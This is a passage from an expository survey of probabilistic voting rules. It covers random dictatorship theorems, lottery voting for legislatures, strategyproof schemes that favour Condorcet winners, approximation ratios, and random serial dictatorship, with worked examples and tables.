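Unanimity is enough for the proof. If every voter ranks z first, a unanimous scheme elects z with probability 1, which again rules out a duple for x and y. If every voter ranks x first, every part of the scheme must elect x. The part that depends only on k's ballot must therefore elect x whenever k ranks x first.

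Anonymity requires the voters' weights to be equal. Suppose only voter 1 ranks a first, so a's probability equals voter 1's weight. If voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots, a's probability becomes voter 2's weight. An anonymous scheme must return the same lottery both times, so the two weights are equal. Uniform random dictatorship is therefore the only anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof scheme when there are at least three alternatives.

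Dutta and colleagues cite two later proofs of the theorem, a geometric one by John Duggan and another by Shasikanta Nandeibam, and Yasuhito Tanaka has published a further one. The conclusion also holds under a weaker incentive condition. McLennan (2011), in *Manipulation in Elections*, considers voters who don't know the other ballots and treat them as independent draws from some distribution. Even if honesty only has to be best on average for every such distribution, an anonymous and ex post efficient scheme must be a random dictatorship. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) strengthens this result by allowing small violations of efficiency.

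### When everyone prefers a compromise

Ex post efficiency compares alternatives with each other. A lottery can meet it and still be worse for every voter than some other lottery. Suppose two voters have opposite rankings but both like b:

| | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of the draw | Expected utility of b for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
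| Voter 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Uniform random dictatorship gives a and c an even chance, although both voters would rather have b. The lottery is not ex ante efficient.

Gibbard's second corollary is that, with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof scheme that is ex ante efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings must be a dictatorship. Such a scheme is also ex post efficient, because moving probability from an alternative to one that everyone prefers raises everyone's expected utility. So it is a random dictatorship, and it remains to show that no voter can have a weight strictly between zero and one.

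Suppose voter 1 has a weight of 0.9 and utilities of 1, 0.95 and 0 for a, b and c, while everyone else's utilities are 0, 0.2 and 1. The draw gives voter 1 an expected utility of 0.9 and the others 0.1. Choosing b for certain would raise these to 0.95 and 0.2, so everyone would gain. For any other weight α between zero and one, the same construction works if b is worth more than α to voter 1 and more than 1 − α to the others. The construction fails only when one voter has a weight of one, because that voter always gets their favourite and can't gain from any change.

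This inefficiency comes partly from strategyproofness and partly from using only voters' rankings. In the two-voter example, if b is worth 0.8 to each voter, any lottery that gives both a and c a positive probability is inefficient, because both voters gain when equal small amounts of probability move from a and c to b. If b is worth only 0.2 to each, any lottery that gives b a positive probability is inefficient, because both gain when b's probability is split equally between a and c. The only lotteries that are efficient in both cases choose a for certain or c for certain. So even a manipulable scheme, if it used only rankings, would have to choose one voter's favorite for certain to guarantee efficiency here.

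When rankings are strict, random dictatorship does satisfy a weaker condition, SD-efficiency, which means that no other lottery stochastically dominates its lottery for all voters. If a lottery q dominated it for every voter, q would give each voter's favourite at least as much probability as random dictatorship does. Only favourites can win under random dictatorship, so their probabilities already add up to one. None of them can rise unless another falls, so q must be the same lottery.

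In the example, choosing b for certain doesn't dominate the draw, because voters who value b at only 0.2 would prefer the draw. SD-efficiency excludes only lotteries that can be identified as wasteful from the rankings alone, whereas ex ante efficiency also excludes those that are wasteful given how strongly the voters feel.

### Common second choices and lone dissenters

Random dictatorship never selects d, the common second choice in the earlier three-voter profile. The problem can be much worse in larger groups. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite among 1,001 alternatives and who all rank the remaining alternative second. This second choice beats every other alternative by 999 votes to 1, yet it can't win under any random dictatorship.

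Under the uniform version, each of these voters has a 0.1% chance of getting their favourite and a 99.9% chance of getting something they like less than the compromise. If a voter's favourite is worth 1 and everything below second place is worth almost nothing, the voter prefers the compromise even if it is worth only slightly more than 0.001. The expected loss is smaller in models that restrict the voters' utilities. For example, if each voter's dissatisfaction is measured by their distance from the winner in a common space, the expected total distance is at most 3 − 2/n times the lowest possible.

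Random dictatorship can also elect an alternative that almost everyone opposes. If 99 of 100 voters rank a first and c last, and the remaining voter ranks c first, c wins with probability 1/100 under the uniform version. Unequal weights can change which voters are able to produce such an outcome, but at least one voter always has positive weight, and that voter's favourite can win even if everyone else ranks it last.

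In *Strategic manipulation in voting games when lotteries and ties are permitted*, Benoît (2002) proved a more general impossibility theorem, which covers rules that use full information about how voters rank lotteries. Lederer concludes from it that strategyproof schemes can elect an alternative that all but one voter ranks last. This conclusion requires the schemes to be unanimous. Gibbard's Scheme 2, the majority vote on a randomly drawn pair, isn't unanimous, and with at least three voters it never elects such an alternative, because that alternative loses to every other one.

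Benoît also showed that no strategyproof scheme can guarantee victory to every alternative that all voters but one rank first. For schemes based on rankings, this follows from the random dictatorship theorem. The guarantee would make the scheme unanimous, and therefore a random dictatorship. Since any voter could be the lone dissenter, each voter's weight would have to be zero, but the weights add up to one.

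Lederer shows that the problem remains when voters are nearly indifferent between their top two alternatives. Suppose an ex post efficient scheme must be strategyproof for voters whose preference for their first choice over their second is 1% as strong as their preference for their second over their third. Then it can't guarantee more than a 97% chance to an alternative that 95 of 100 voters rank first. In Lederer's view, so much randomness makes strategyproof schemes unacceptable for many applications, particularly when there is a clear winner.

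### Ballots that record intensity

A ranking doesn't show whether a voter values b at 0.8 or 0.2, so a scheme might do better if voters reported these values. For instance, they could score each alternative from 0 to 100, and the scheme could favour b if everyone gave it a high score.

Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, studied procedures in which the players' strategies determine a lottery. A strategy can be any kind of ballot, including a list of scores. A procedure is straightforward if every player, whatever their utilities, has a strategy that is at least as good as any other no matter what the other players do. Gibbard proved that, with finitely many alternatives, players and strategies, every straightforward procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple parts once each player's strategies are limited to a set that still includes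 such a best strategy for every utility function.

A unilateral part can take into account how strongly its voter prefers one alternative to another. For example, it could let voter 1 choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. If voter 1 values a at 1 and c at 0, they would take b if they value it at 0.8 and the gamble if they value it at 0.2. But a unanimous scheme must elect any alternative that is everyone's favourite, so the choices it offers voter 1 must include each alternative for certain. Voter 1 then always takes their favourite, regardless of how much they like the others.

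Gibbard's finiteness condition excludes ballots on which voters can report any number as a utility. Hylland's unpublished 1980 theorem covers these ballots and also leaves only random dictatorships. Dutta and colleagues state the theorem for unanimous schemes with at least three alternatives, where each voter has a single favourite with a utility of 1 and a worst alternative with a utility of 0. Hylland allowed several favourites, which leads to weak random dictatorships. Instead of unanimity, he used a version of citizens' sovereignty, the condition that the voters can bring about any alternative.

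Dutta and colleagues tried to give a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem in 2007, but John Hegeman found a gap in it. The proof makes each of two voters almost indifferent between two alternatives, and it assumes without justification that the order in which this happens doesn't matter. In their 2008 correction, they could close the gap only by adding assumptions, one of which is that an alternative gets no probability if every voter ranks it last. The theorem doesn't depend on this proof, since Hylland and Nandeibam had both already proved it by a different method.

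The theorem depends on voters who are almost indifferent between their first and second choices. Dutta and colleagues show this with a scheme for two voters and three alternatives in which any two different utilities must be at least η apart. If the voters have different favourites and both value the third alternative at 0.5 or more, the scheme gives that alternative a probability of up to η/(1 + η) and splits the rest equally between the favourites. If they agree on a favourite, it wins for certain. In all other cases, each voter's favourite wins with probability 1/2.

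With η = 0.1, the compromise can get a probability of 1/11. When both voters value b at 0.8, each then expects a utility of about 0.53, compared with 0.5 from random dictatorship and 0.8 from b for certain. If the probability were higher, a voter could gain by lying. Suppose voter 1 values c at 1, a at 0.9 and b at 0, while voter 2 ranks b first, c second and a last, and values c at 0.5 or more. Honest voting gives b and c an even chance. By pretending to prefer a to c, voter 1 can turn c into the compromise, which reduces the chance of b. This also moves some probability from c to a, but the loss is small if voter 1 values a nearly as much as c.

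So the scheme can give the compromise less and less probability as η shrinks. Dutta and colleagues argue that unanimous and strategyproof schemes must approach a random dictatorship in this way, wherever their lotteries converge. Their argument relies on the 2007 proof, so it has the same gap. They also suspect that few such schemes exist when there are four or more alternatives.

### Lottery voting as fair representation

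Under uniform random dictatorship, a group's chance of getting its favourite equals its share of the voters. This is a drawback when 99 people out of 100 agree on a single decision, but it can be an advantage when a population elects a whole legislature. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) develops this idea as a thought experiment. People vote in local districts, and an official draws one ballot at random in each district. The candidate named on that ballot wins the seat, so a candidate with 60% of the vote has a 60% chance of winning.

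Over many districts, each party's share of seats comes close to its share of votes. Amar calculates that a party with 5% support in each of 100 districts would have about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats, and a less than 0.6% chance of winning none. Under majority rule, it would never win a seat.

Amar's main concern is minorities that regularly lose elections under majority rule. If a minority makes up 40% of the voters in every district, it may win no seats under majority rule, while lottery voting gives it 40% of the seats on average. Lottery voting also prevents the party in power from raising its expected number of seats by redrawing districts, as long as the districts have equal numbers of voters. Under majority rule, a party with only 26% of the voters could control a legislature by winning just over half the districts with just over half the vote in each.

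Amar also favours lottery voting because it gives people an incentive to vote honestly. Supporters of a small party no longer have to choose the lesser of two evils, because voting for their favourite can't help elect someone they like less. Lottery voting also changes politicians' incentives. Amar imagines an incumbent with 60% support considering a policy with a 90% chance of winning over another 30% of voters and a 10% chance of losing half the existing supporters. Under majority rule, the incumbent would avoid the policy because it puts a certain victory at risk. Under lottery voting, the policy raises the incumbent's chance of re-election from 60% to 84%.

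One objection concerns legitimacy, since a district's seat can go to someone whom nearly all its voters rejected. Amar answers that a local majority of 51% isn't entitled to win every time, and that over the years each group would get its turn. In the meantime, some voters would have to rely on like-minded legislators from other districts. Amar concedes that this is a disadvantage compared with cumulative voting, in which each voter in a multi-member district can give several votes to the same candidate. He also considers cumulative voting more politically realistic. When he returned to lottery voting in *Lottery Voting* (1995), he again presented the method as a thought experiment.

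Accountability is weaker under lottery voting than under majority rule, but it doesn't disappear, because each additional supporter improves a candidate's chances. Good performance wouldn't improve anyone's chances if a city chose its officials by lot from all citizens, as ancient Athens often did. Still, an incumbent with 90% support has a one-in-ten chance of losing, and a legislator from a party with 5% support is very unlikely to serve a second term. Amar accepts that small parties would have less experienced legislators as a result. He adds that such a legislator might neglect the party's own voters to attract a broader following.

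The danger from extremists depends on the office. If 2% of people vote for eccentrics, Amar expects about one eccentric in an assembly of 50, who can do little harm. But an eccentric governor could paralyse a state, so Amar rejects lottery voting for executive offices. In the comments on *Chancy Elections* (2009), a philosophy blog post, one reader raises the same objection about presidents: if 1% of voters support a fringe candidate, nobody should want that candidate to have a 1% chance of winning. Another replies that 1% of the voters would want that. This reply explains why the draw treats voters equally, but it doesn't address how much damage a bad president could do. If fringe candidates had 1% support in each of 50 elections, the chance of at least one winning would be about 40%.

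Amar also considers a safeguard against a different problem: people might vote for themselves in the hope of winning a well-paid office. Officials could draw only from ballots that name a candidate with more than, say, 1% of the vote. But this would give some voters a reason to lie. Suppose a voter's favourite has five supporters out of 1,000. Officials would discard all five ballots, so the voter would do better to name a second choice who is above the threshold. The random dictatorship theorem implies that any such safeguard gives some voters a reason to lie if it changes the lottery and keeps the rule unanimous.

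Amar also rejects lottery voting for individual bills, because the losing side could propose its bill again the next day. A bill with 10% support would have an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. A ban on repeated proposals would be hard to enforce because legislators could make small changes and call the bill new. They also sometimes have good reason to reconsider a bill. Amar's legislature would therefore vote on bills by majority rule. His argument for fair representation relies on filling many seats at fixed intervals, so it gives little support to random dictatorship for making a single decision.

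## Strategyproof rules that favour majority winners

Random dictatorship can't elect a compromise that nobody ranks first, even if it is the Condorcet winner, the alternative that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. With at least three voters and three alternatives, no strategyproof scheme elects the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one, even if the scheme uses chance when there isn't.

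### Lying to create a cycle

Brandt and colleagues prove this for three voters and three alternatives with two profiles. In the first, one voter ranks a over b over c, another b over c over a, and the third c over a over b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so there is no Condorcet winner. The scheme must still give some alternative, say a, a positive probability.

Suppose voter 1's true ranking is a, c, b. Then c is the Condorcet winner, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to a, and voters 1 and 3 prefer it to b. If voter 1 is honest, c wins for certain. If voter 1 swaps c and b, the cycle returns and a has a chance of winning. The honest lottery doesn't dominate this one, so voter 1 gains by lying if they care mostly about getting a. If a has no chance in the cycle, b or c must have one, and voter 2 or voter 3 can then gain in the same way.

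How many voters would want to tell this lie depends on the lottery. If the scheme gives all three alternatives in the cycle an equal chance, the lie benefits voters whose utility for c is less than halfway from their utility for b to their utility for a. For example, a voter with utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for a, c and b has an expected utility of 4 from voting honestly and about 4.7 from lying.

Voters who like their second choice more than this have the opposite incentive. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is a, b, c, with utilities of 10, 6 and 0, so the honest profile is the cycle. The equal lottery gives voter 1 an expected utility of about 5.3. If voter 1 swaps a and b, b becomes the Condorcet winner and voter 1 gets 6.

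Changing the lottery for the cycle doesn't help. Suppose each voter's utilities are 1, v and 0. In the cycle, each alternative is first for one voter, second for another and last for the third, so any lottery gives the three voters a total expected utility of 1 + v. Each voter could get v by lying to make their second choice the Condorcet winner. For none of them to gain, 1 + v must be at least 3v, so v can be at most 1/2. The same calculation for lies that create a cycle shows that v must be at least 1/2. With three alternatives, the scheme is therefore strategyproof only for voters whose utility for their second choice is exactly halfway between their utilities for their first and last.

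Lederer proves that this exception disappears with four or more alternatives. The first argument now requires the second choice's utility to be at most halfway from the worst choice's to the best's, and the second argument requires the second-to-last choice's utility to be at least halfway. These requirements conflict because voters prefer their second choice to their second-to-last. The proof covers five voters, seven voters, and any number from nine up. It needs only one utility function for each ranking and works with any choice of utility values, so the impossibility is hard to attribute to contrived utility functions.

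Electing the Condorcet winner would be strategyproof if every possible profile had one. If x is the Condorcet winner when a voter is honest and y is the Condorcet winner when the voter lies, the lie must have reversed the majority between x and y. The voter must therefore prefer x to y, and loses by lying. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, show that the set of profiles with a Condorcet winner is essentially as large as a set can be while allowing attractive strategyproof schemes.

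When voters can submit any ranking, a rule that is strategyproof in the strong sense can only guarantee a Condorcet winner some probability below one. Maximal lotteries and some of Brandt and Lederer's schemes always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, but they are not strategyproof in this sense.

### Barberà's two families

To find out how large this probability can be, we need a manageable description of all the schemes being compared. *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework* (Barberà, 1979) shows that a scheme is anonymous (it treats all voters alike), neutral (it treats all alternatives alike) and strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of a *point voting scheme* and a *supporting size scheme*.

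A point voting scheme looks only at the positions of the alternatives on the ballots. Each voter adds s₁ to the probability of their first choice, s₂ to that of their second, and so on down to sₘ. The scores must satisfy

s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ ≥ 0 and s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ = 1/n,

so that the n voters together hand out a total probability of one. Uniform random dictatorship is the point voting scheme with s₁ = 1/n and all other scores zero.

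A supporting size scheme looks only at head-to-head support. If i of the n voters prefer x to y, this comparison adds tᵢ to the probability of x and tₙ₋ᵢ to the probability of y. The scores must satisfy

tₙ ≥ tₙ₋₁ ≥ … ≥ t₀ ≥ 0 and tᵢ + tₙ₋ᵢ = 2/(m(m − 1)).

There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives, so the probabilities again add up to one.

Point voting schemes and supporting size schemes are symmetric versions of Gibbard's unilateral and duple schemes, respectively. A point voting scheme amounts to drawing a voter at random and then drawing a position on that voter's ballot, with higher positions at least as likely as lower ones. A supporting size scheme amounts to drawing a pair of alternatives at random and choosing between them, where an alternative's chance of being chosen never falls as more voters prefer it to the other.

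The *randomized Copeland rule* belongs to the second family. An alternative earns one point for each alternative it beats by majority and half a point for each tie. Its probability of winning is proportional to its points. This is the same as Gibbard's Scheme 2, which draws a pair at random and chooses between them by majority vote, with a fair coin for ties. In score form, tᵢ is 2/(m(m − 1)) if i > n/2, 1/(m(m − 1)) if i = n/2, and zero otherwise.

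The randomized Borda rule belongs to both families because its scores can be described either as falling in equal steps from one position to the next or as rising in equal steps with each additional supporter. It too draws two alternatives at random, but then lets one randomly drawn voter choose between them.

For the earlier profile with ballots a, d, b, c, then b, d, c, a, then c, d, a, b, the scores and results are:

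| Scheme | Scores | a, b and c each | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | s = (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Randomized Borda | s = (1/6, 1/9, 1/18, 0) | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Randomized Copeland | (t₃, t₂, t₁, t₀) = (1/6, 1/6, 0, 0) | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Under the Copeland rule, d wins whenever the pair drawn includes it, which happens half the time. Under the Borda rule, when the pair includes d, it wins only two times out of three, because one of the three voters prefers the rival.

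This difference grows with the electorate. Suppose 101 voters choose among four alternatives and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others by 51 votes to 50. The Copeland rule still elects it with probability 1/2, but the Borda rule elects it with probability of only about 0.2525, barely more than the 0.25 it would have if the winner were picked uniformly at random. The drawback of the Copeland rule is that it ignores the size of majorities, so a win by one vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

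### At most 2/m for the Condorcet winner

Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and m alternatives, no strategyproof scheme can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of more than 2/m. This limit is 50% with four alternatives and 2% with 100. The randomized Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof scheme that reaches it.

The proof starts by reducing the problem to Barberà's two families. Suppose a strategyproof scheme guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of α. Randomly shuffling the names of the voters and alternatives before applying the scheme, then restoring the alternatives' names, produces an anonymous and neutral scheme. The new scheme is still strategyproof because it is a mixture of strategyproof schemes, and it still guarantees α because a Condorcet winner remains one under any new name. So if no anonymous and neutral strategyproof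 scheme can guarantee the Condorcet winner more than 2/m, no strategyproof scheme can.

For a supporting size scheme, the limit follows from the definition. Each alternative takes part in m − 1 comparisons, and each comparison adds at most 2/(m(m − 1)) to its probability. The total is therefore at most 2/m, which is the chance that a random pair includes the alternative.

Point voting schemes need a different argument, because a first choice can get much more than 2/m. These schemes base an alternative's probability on its positions on the ballots, which don't always determine whether it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and a third ranks b, c, a. Here a is the Condorcet winner, since two of the three voters rank it first. If one of the first two voters swaps a and c, submitting c, b, a, then b becomes the Condorcet winner. But b hasn't moved on any ballot, so a point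 voting scheme must give it the same probability in both profiles. In the original profile, a and b must therefore each have a probability of at least α, so α is at most 1/2, which is below the limit of 2/3 for three alternatives.

The same idea works with more alternatives. With three voters, an alternative can become the Condorcet winner while keeping its positions if there are only m − 1 places above it in total, because the other alternatives can then be rearranged so that each ranks above it for only one voter. The proof constructs a profile in which at least half of the alternatives meet a similar condition. Their probabilities can sum to at most 1, so a rule cannot guarantee each of them more than 2/m. A slightly longer argument shows that point voting schemes never quite reach this limit, and adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends the result to larger electorates.

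Point voting schemes do much worse than this in large electorates. Every one except the randomized Borda rule gives the Condorcet winner a probability below 1/m in some profile, which is worse than ignoring the ballots and drawing an alternative uniformly at random. The randomized Borda rule guarantees the Condorcet winner slightly more than 1/m.

Under the Copeland rule, no alternative can win with probability above 2/m. With 100 alternatives, one that every voter ranks first wins only 2% of the time, whereas random dictatorship would always elect it. More generally, a Condorcet winner is more likely to win under uniform random dictatorship if more than a 2/m share of voters rank it first. Unless there are few alternatives, the Copeland rule therefore has an advantage only for compromise alternatives that very few voters rank first.

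It therefore matters who controls the list of alternatives. Suppose a beats b in a two-way vote. If they are the only alternatives, the Copeland rule elects a for certain. If b's supporters nominate eight more alternatives much like b, and a beats each of them too, a's chance falls to 1/5. Electowiki's *Random Pair* calls this a "teaming incentive". Strategyproofness does not prevent it, because the added nominations lower a's chance even if every voter is honest.

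The rule is the only anonymous, neutral and strategyproof scheme that never elects a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses to every other one.

### Allowing a little inefficiency

With at least three alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategyproof schemes that never elect a *dominated* alternative. An alternative is dominated if every voter prefers the same other alternative to it. But a group might accept a chance of electing a dominated alternative that is too small to notice, such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, in exchange for a much better scheme.

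Brandt and colleagues show that letting dominated alternatives win with a small probability does not allow a much better strategyproof scheme. Suppose a strategyproof scheme for m ≥ 3 alternatives never gives a dominated alternative a probability above (1 − ε)/m. Then the scheme is a mixture of strategyproof schemes in which a random dictatorship has a weight of at least ε. With four alternatives, a limit of 1% for each dominated alternative makes the scheme at least 96% random dictatorship. With 100 alternatives, a limit of 0.1% makes it at least 90% random dictatorship, but a limit of 1% does not require any random dictatorship, because choosing each alternative with equal probability already meets it.

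Most of the proof concerns schemes with no random dictatorship part. Every such scheme, if strategyproof, gives some dominated alternative a probability of at least 1/m in some profile, which is no better than picking an alternative uniformly at random. The general result follows from this. If a scheme has a random dictatorship part with weight γ, the rest of the scheme gives some dominated alternative at least 1/m in some profile, so the whole scheme gives it at least (1 − γ)/m. Keeping this below (1 − ε)/m requires γ to be at least ε.

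A scheme's weight γ depends on how much an alternative gains in probability when a voter moves it from second place to first. The smallest possible gain is that voter's share of the random dictatorship part, and γ is the sum of these shares over all voters. Under the randomized Copeland rule with at least three voters, γ is zero because for each voter there is a profile in which the swap changes no majority. Under the randomized Borda rule with m alternatives, γ is 2/(m(m − 1)), which is 1/6 for four alternatives and about 0.02% for 100.

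The limit applies to each dominated alternative separately, so their combined probability can be much higher. If all voters submit the same ranking of 100 alternatives, the Copeland rule elects one of the 99 dominated alternatives with probability 98%. Every anonymous, neutral and strategyproof scheme without a random dictatorship part sometimes gives dominated alternatives a total probability of at least 1/2.

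### Compromise against efficiency

The third result connects the other two. If a strategyproof scheme guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of α, then in some profile it gives a dominated alternative at least

α · (m − 2)/(m − 1).

This holds for at least four alternatives and at least five voters. With four alternatives, a scheme that guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of 1/2 must sometimes give a dominated alternative 1/3. With 100 alternatives, a scheme that guarantees the Condorcet winner 2% must sometimes give a dominated alternative at least 1.98%, which is almost as much.

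The reason is that a strategyproof scheme can't reward a good second choice only when it is needed. Consider a profile in which every voter ranks x first and y second. Here x dominates y, but y beats every alternative except x and is second on every ballot, like d in the three-voter profile.

A point voting scheme can't distinguish these two situations. If the Condorcet winner is nobody's first choice, its probability is at most n · s₂, which is exactly what y gets when all voters rank it second. A supporting size scheme does only slightly better. A Condorcet winner wins all m − 1 pairwise comparisons and y wins m − 2, so y gets at least (m − 2)/(m − 1) of the probability that a Condorcet winner with bare majorities gets.

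Among anonymous and neutral schemes, only mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the randomized Copeland rule achieve the best possible ratio. Gibbard's Scheme 3 is one such mixture, which chooses between these two rules by coin toss. The table compares it with the other schemes, showing for each number of alternatives the minimum probability that a Condorcet winner is chosen and the maximum probability that a dominated alternative is chosen.

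| Scheme | Condorcet winner, m = 4 | Dominated, m = 4 | Condorcet winner, m = 100 | Dominated, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random alternative | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Randomized Borda, many voters | just over 25% | 33.3% | just over 1% | 1.98% |
| Randomized Copeland | 50% | 33.3% | 2% | 1.98% |
| Scheme 3 | 25% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.99% |

In a large electorate, Scheme 3 guarantees the Condorcet winner almost as high a probability as the Borda rule does, with half the worst-case inefficiency. So Gibbard's "unattractive" examples are among the best strategyproof schemes by these two measures. Which mixture to prefer depends on how often a group expects to need a compromise that few people rank first. The choice matters with four alternatives but matters little with 100, because every scheme on the list then gives such a compromise a probability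 of 2% or less in the worst case.

### Approximating familiar voting rules

A group might not need the exact winner under a familiar rule if a strategyproof scheme reliably elected an alternative nearly as good. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, studies rules that give each alternative a score and elect the one with the highest. A scheme's *approximation ratio* is the smallest value, across all profiles, of the expected score of the alternative it elects divided by the highest score. A ratio of 1 means the scheme always elects a top scorer.

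In plurality voting, the score is the number of first places. The natural strategyproof counterpart is uniform random dictatorship, which elects each alternative with a probability proportional to this score. Procaccia's calculation gives it a ratio of at least 2/(√m + 1). Suppose there are 110 voters and 100 alternatives, and the most popular alternative has 11 first places while each of the others has one. The draw elects the favourite with probability 1/10, so the expected score is

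1/10 · 11 + 9/10 · 1 = 2,

and the ratio is 2/11, or about 0.18.

No strategyproof scheme can do much better. For any such scheme with 100 voters and 100 alternatives, Procaccia shows how to find a profile in which ten voters share a favourite and no other alternative has more than one first place. The favourite wins with probability at most 1/5, because the scheme's random draw rarely selects one of those ten voters or a pair that includes their favourite. The expected score is then at most 2.8, while the favourite scores 10. In general, the ratio can't exceed 3/√m, where m is the number of alternatives, so it approaches zero as m grows.

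The ratios for Borda and Copeland scores look much better. For m ≥ 4 alternatives, the randomized version of each rule has a ratio of m/(2(m − 1)). The three-voter profile is a worst case for the Copeland rule, because d has a score of 3 and the others have 1 each. The expected score is therefore 1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 1 = 2, and the ratio is 2/3.

| Score | Strategyproof scheme | Ratio, m = 4 | Ratio, m = 100 | Random alternative, m = 100 |
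|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Uniform random dictatorship | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Borda | Randomized Borda | 0.67 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Copeland | Randomized Copeland | 0.67 | 0.505 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that a ratio near 1/2 means little for Borda and Copeland scores. The average score is always half of the highest possible one, so a blind draw, which ignores the ballots, already reaches 1/2. Procaccia proves that the best ratio any strategyproof scheme can achieve for either score approaches 1/2 as the number of alternatives grows. For Copeland scores with 100 alternatives, the proof puts the limit at about 0.515, so there is almost no room to improve on 0.505. For plurality, the ratio is low, but random dictatorship does 18 times as well as a blind draw.

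The maximin rule is the hardest to approximate. It scores an alternative by the number of votes it gets in its worst head-to-head contest, so the score can depend on a single pair that a random draw is unlikely to include. In Procaccia's profiles, which have m alternatives, one alternative scores at least m/2 and all the others score 1. No strategyproof scheme achieves a ratio above 6/m, which is 6% for 100 alternatives.

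Some ratios depend more on the scoring system than on the scheme. Under the veto rule, each voter gives a point to every alternative except their last choice. With 100 alternatives, a strategyproof scheme can reach a ratio of 0.99, but so can choosing an alternative uniformly at random, because the average alternative gets a point from 99% of voters. If the goal is instead to minimize vetoes, the best alternative may have none, and a ratio is no longer meaningful.

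Procaccia finds it difficult to argue that these results circumvent the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But two schemes with almost the same ratio can behave quite differently. Picking one of 100 alternatives at random elects a Condorcet loser 1% of the time and gives voters no influence. The randomized Copeland rule never elects a Condorcet loser, and a voter can sometimes improve an alternative's chances by ranking it higher.

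## Random serial dictatorship

If voters may rank alternatives as equally good, random dictatorship doesn't always produce a winner, because the voter drawn may have several favourites. Choosing among them by coin toss can violate ex post efficiency, which for ballots with ties requires that an alternative have no chance of winning if another is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b equally and ranks c last, while voter 2 ranks b over a over c. If a coin settles voter 1's tie, a wins with probability 1/4, although b would be just as good for voter 1 and better for voter 2.

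Random serial dictatorship avoids the waste by letting other voters break the tie:

1. Draw an order of the voters, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. The first voter strikes out every alternative except their favourites.
3. Each later voter strikes out all but their favourites among the alternatives that remain.
4. After the last voter, the remaining alternative wins. If several remain, every voter is indifferent among them, so any of them will do.

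In the example, b now wins in both orders. If every voter has a single favourite, the first voter's favourite wins, so the rule is the same as uniform random dictatorship. If the order is fixed, the rule is the serial dictatorship from Gibbard's example of ballots with ties.

The rule can select a compromise, but only if the voters lose nothing by it. Suppose that the three voters in the earlier profile, who have different favourites and all rank d second, instead like d exactly as much as their favourites. The first voter then keeps d and one other alternative, the second keeps only d, and d is certain to win. If all three prefer their own favourite to d, even slightly, the rule never selects d.

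### Why it is strategyproof and ex post efficient

In any fixed order, the earlier voters determine which alternatives remain when a voter's turn comes, and the voter's own ballot doesn't affect this set. An honest ballot narrows the set to the voter's favourites, and later voters can only choose among those, so the voter gets one of the best alternatives still available. A false ballot also leads to one of the alternatives that remained at the voter's turn, so it can't lead to a better one. This holds for every order, and the draw of the order doesn't depend on the ballots, so no lie can raise a voter's expected utility.

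To show ex post efficiency, suppose every voter likes y at least as much as x, and one voter, k, likes y more. Any voter who keeps x also keeps y if it is still available. So if x is still available at voter k's turn, y is too, and voter k strikes out x. Therefore x can't win under any order of the voters.

### A wasteful lottery over efficient outcomes

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, give an example in which random serial dictatorship is not SD-efficient. There are four voters, some of whom have ties:

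| | Best | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, c | | b, d |
| Voter 2 | b, d | | a, c |
| Voter 3 | a, d | b | c |
| Voter 4 | b, c | a | d |

Each voter goes first in six of the 24 orders. If voter 3 goes first, a and d remain. Voters 1 and 4 prefer a to d, and voter 2 prefers d to a, so a wins in four of the six orders and d in two. If voter 1 goes first, a and c remain. Voter 2 is indifferent between them, so the choice falls to voter 3, who prefers a, or voter 4, who prefers c, whichever comes earlier. The full count is:

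| First voter | a wins | b wins | c wins | d wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The lottery is therefore (7/24, 7/24, 5/24, 5/24). Compare it with a fair coin toss between a and b:

- Voter 1 cares only about the chance of a or c, which is 1/2 under both lotteries.
- Voter 2 cares only about the chance of b or d, which is also 1/2 under both.
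- Voter 3 has a 1/2 chance of a or d under both, but the coin toss cuts the chance of c, their worst alternative, from 5/24 to zero.
- Voter 4 has a 1/2 chance of b or c under both, but the coin toss cuts the chance of d, their worst alternative, from 5/24 to zero.

The coin toss is therefore at least as good for every voter, and better for voters 3 and 4, under any utilities consistent with their rankings. For example, if voter 3's utilities are 1 for a and d, 0.9 for b and 0 for c, the coin toss raises voter 3's expected utility from about 0.76 to 0.95.

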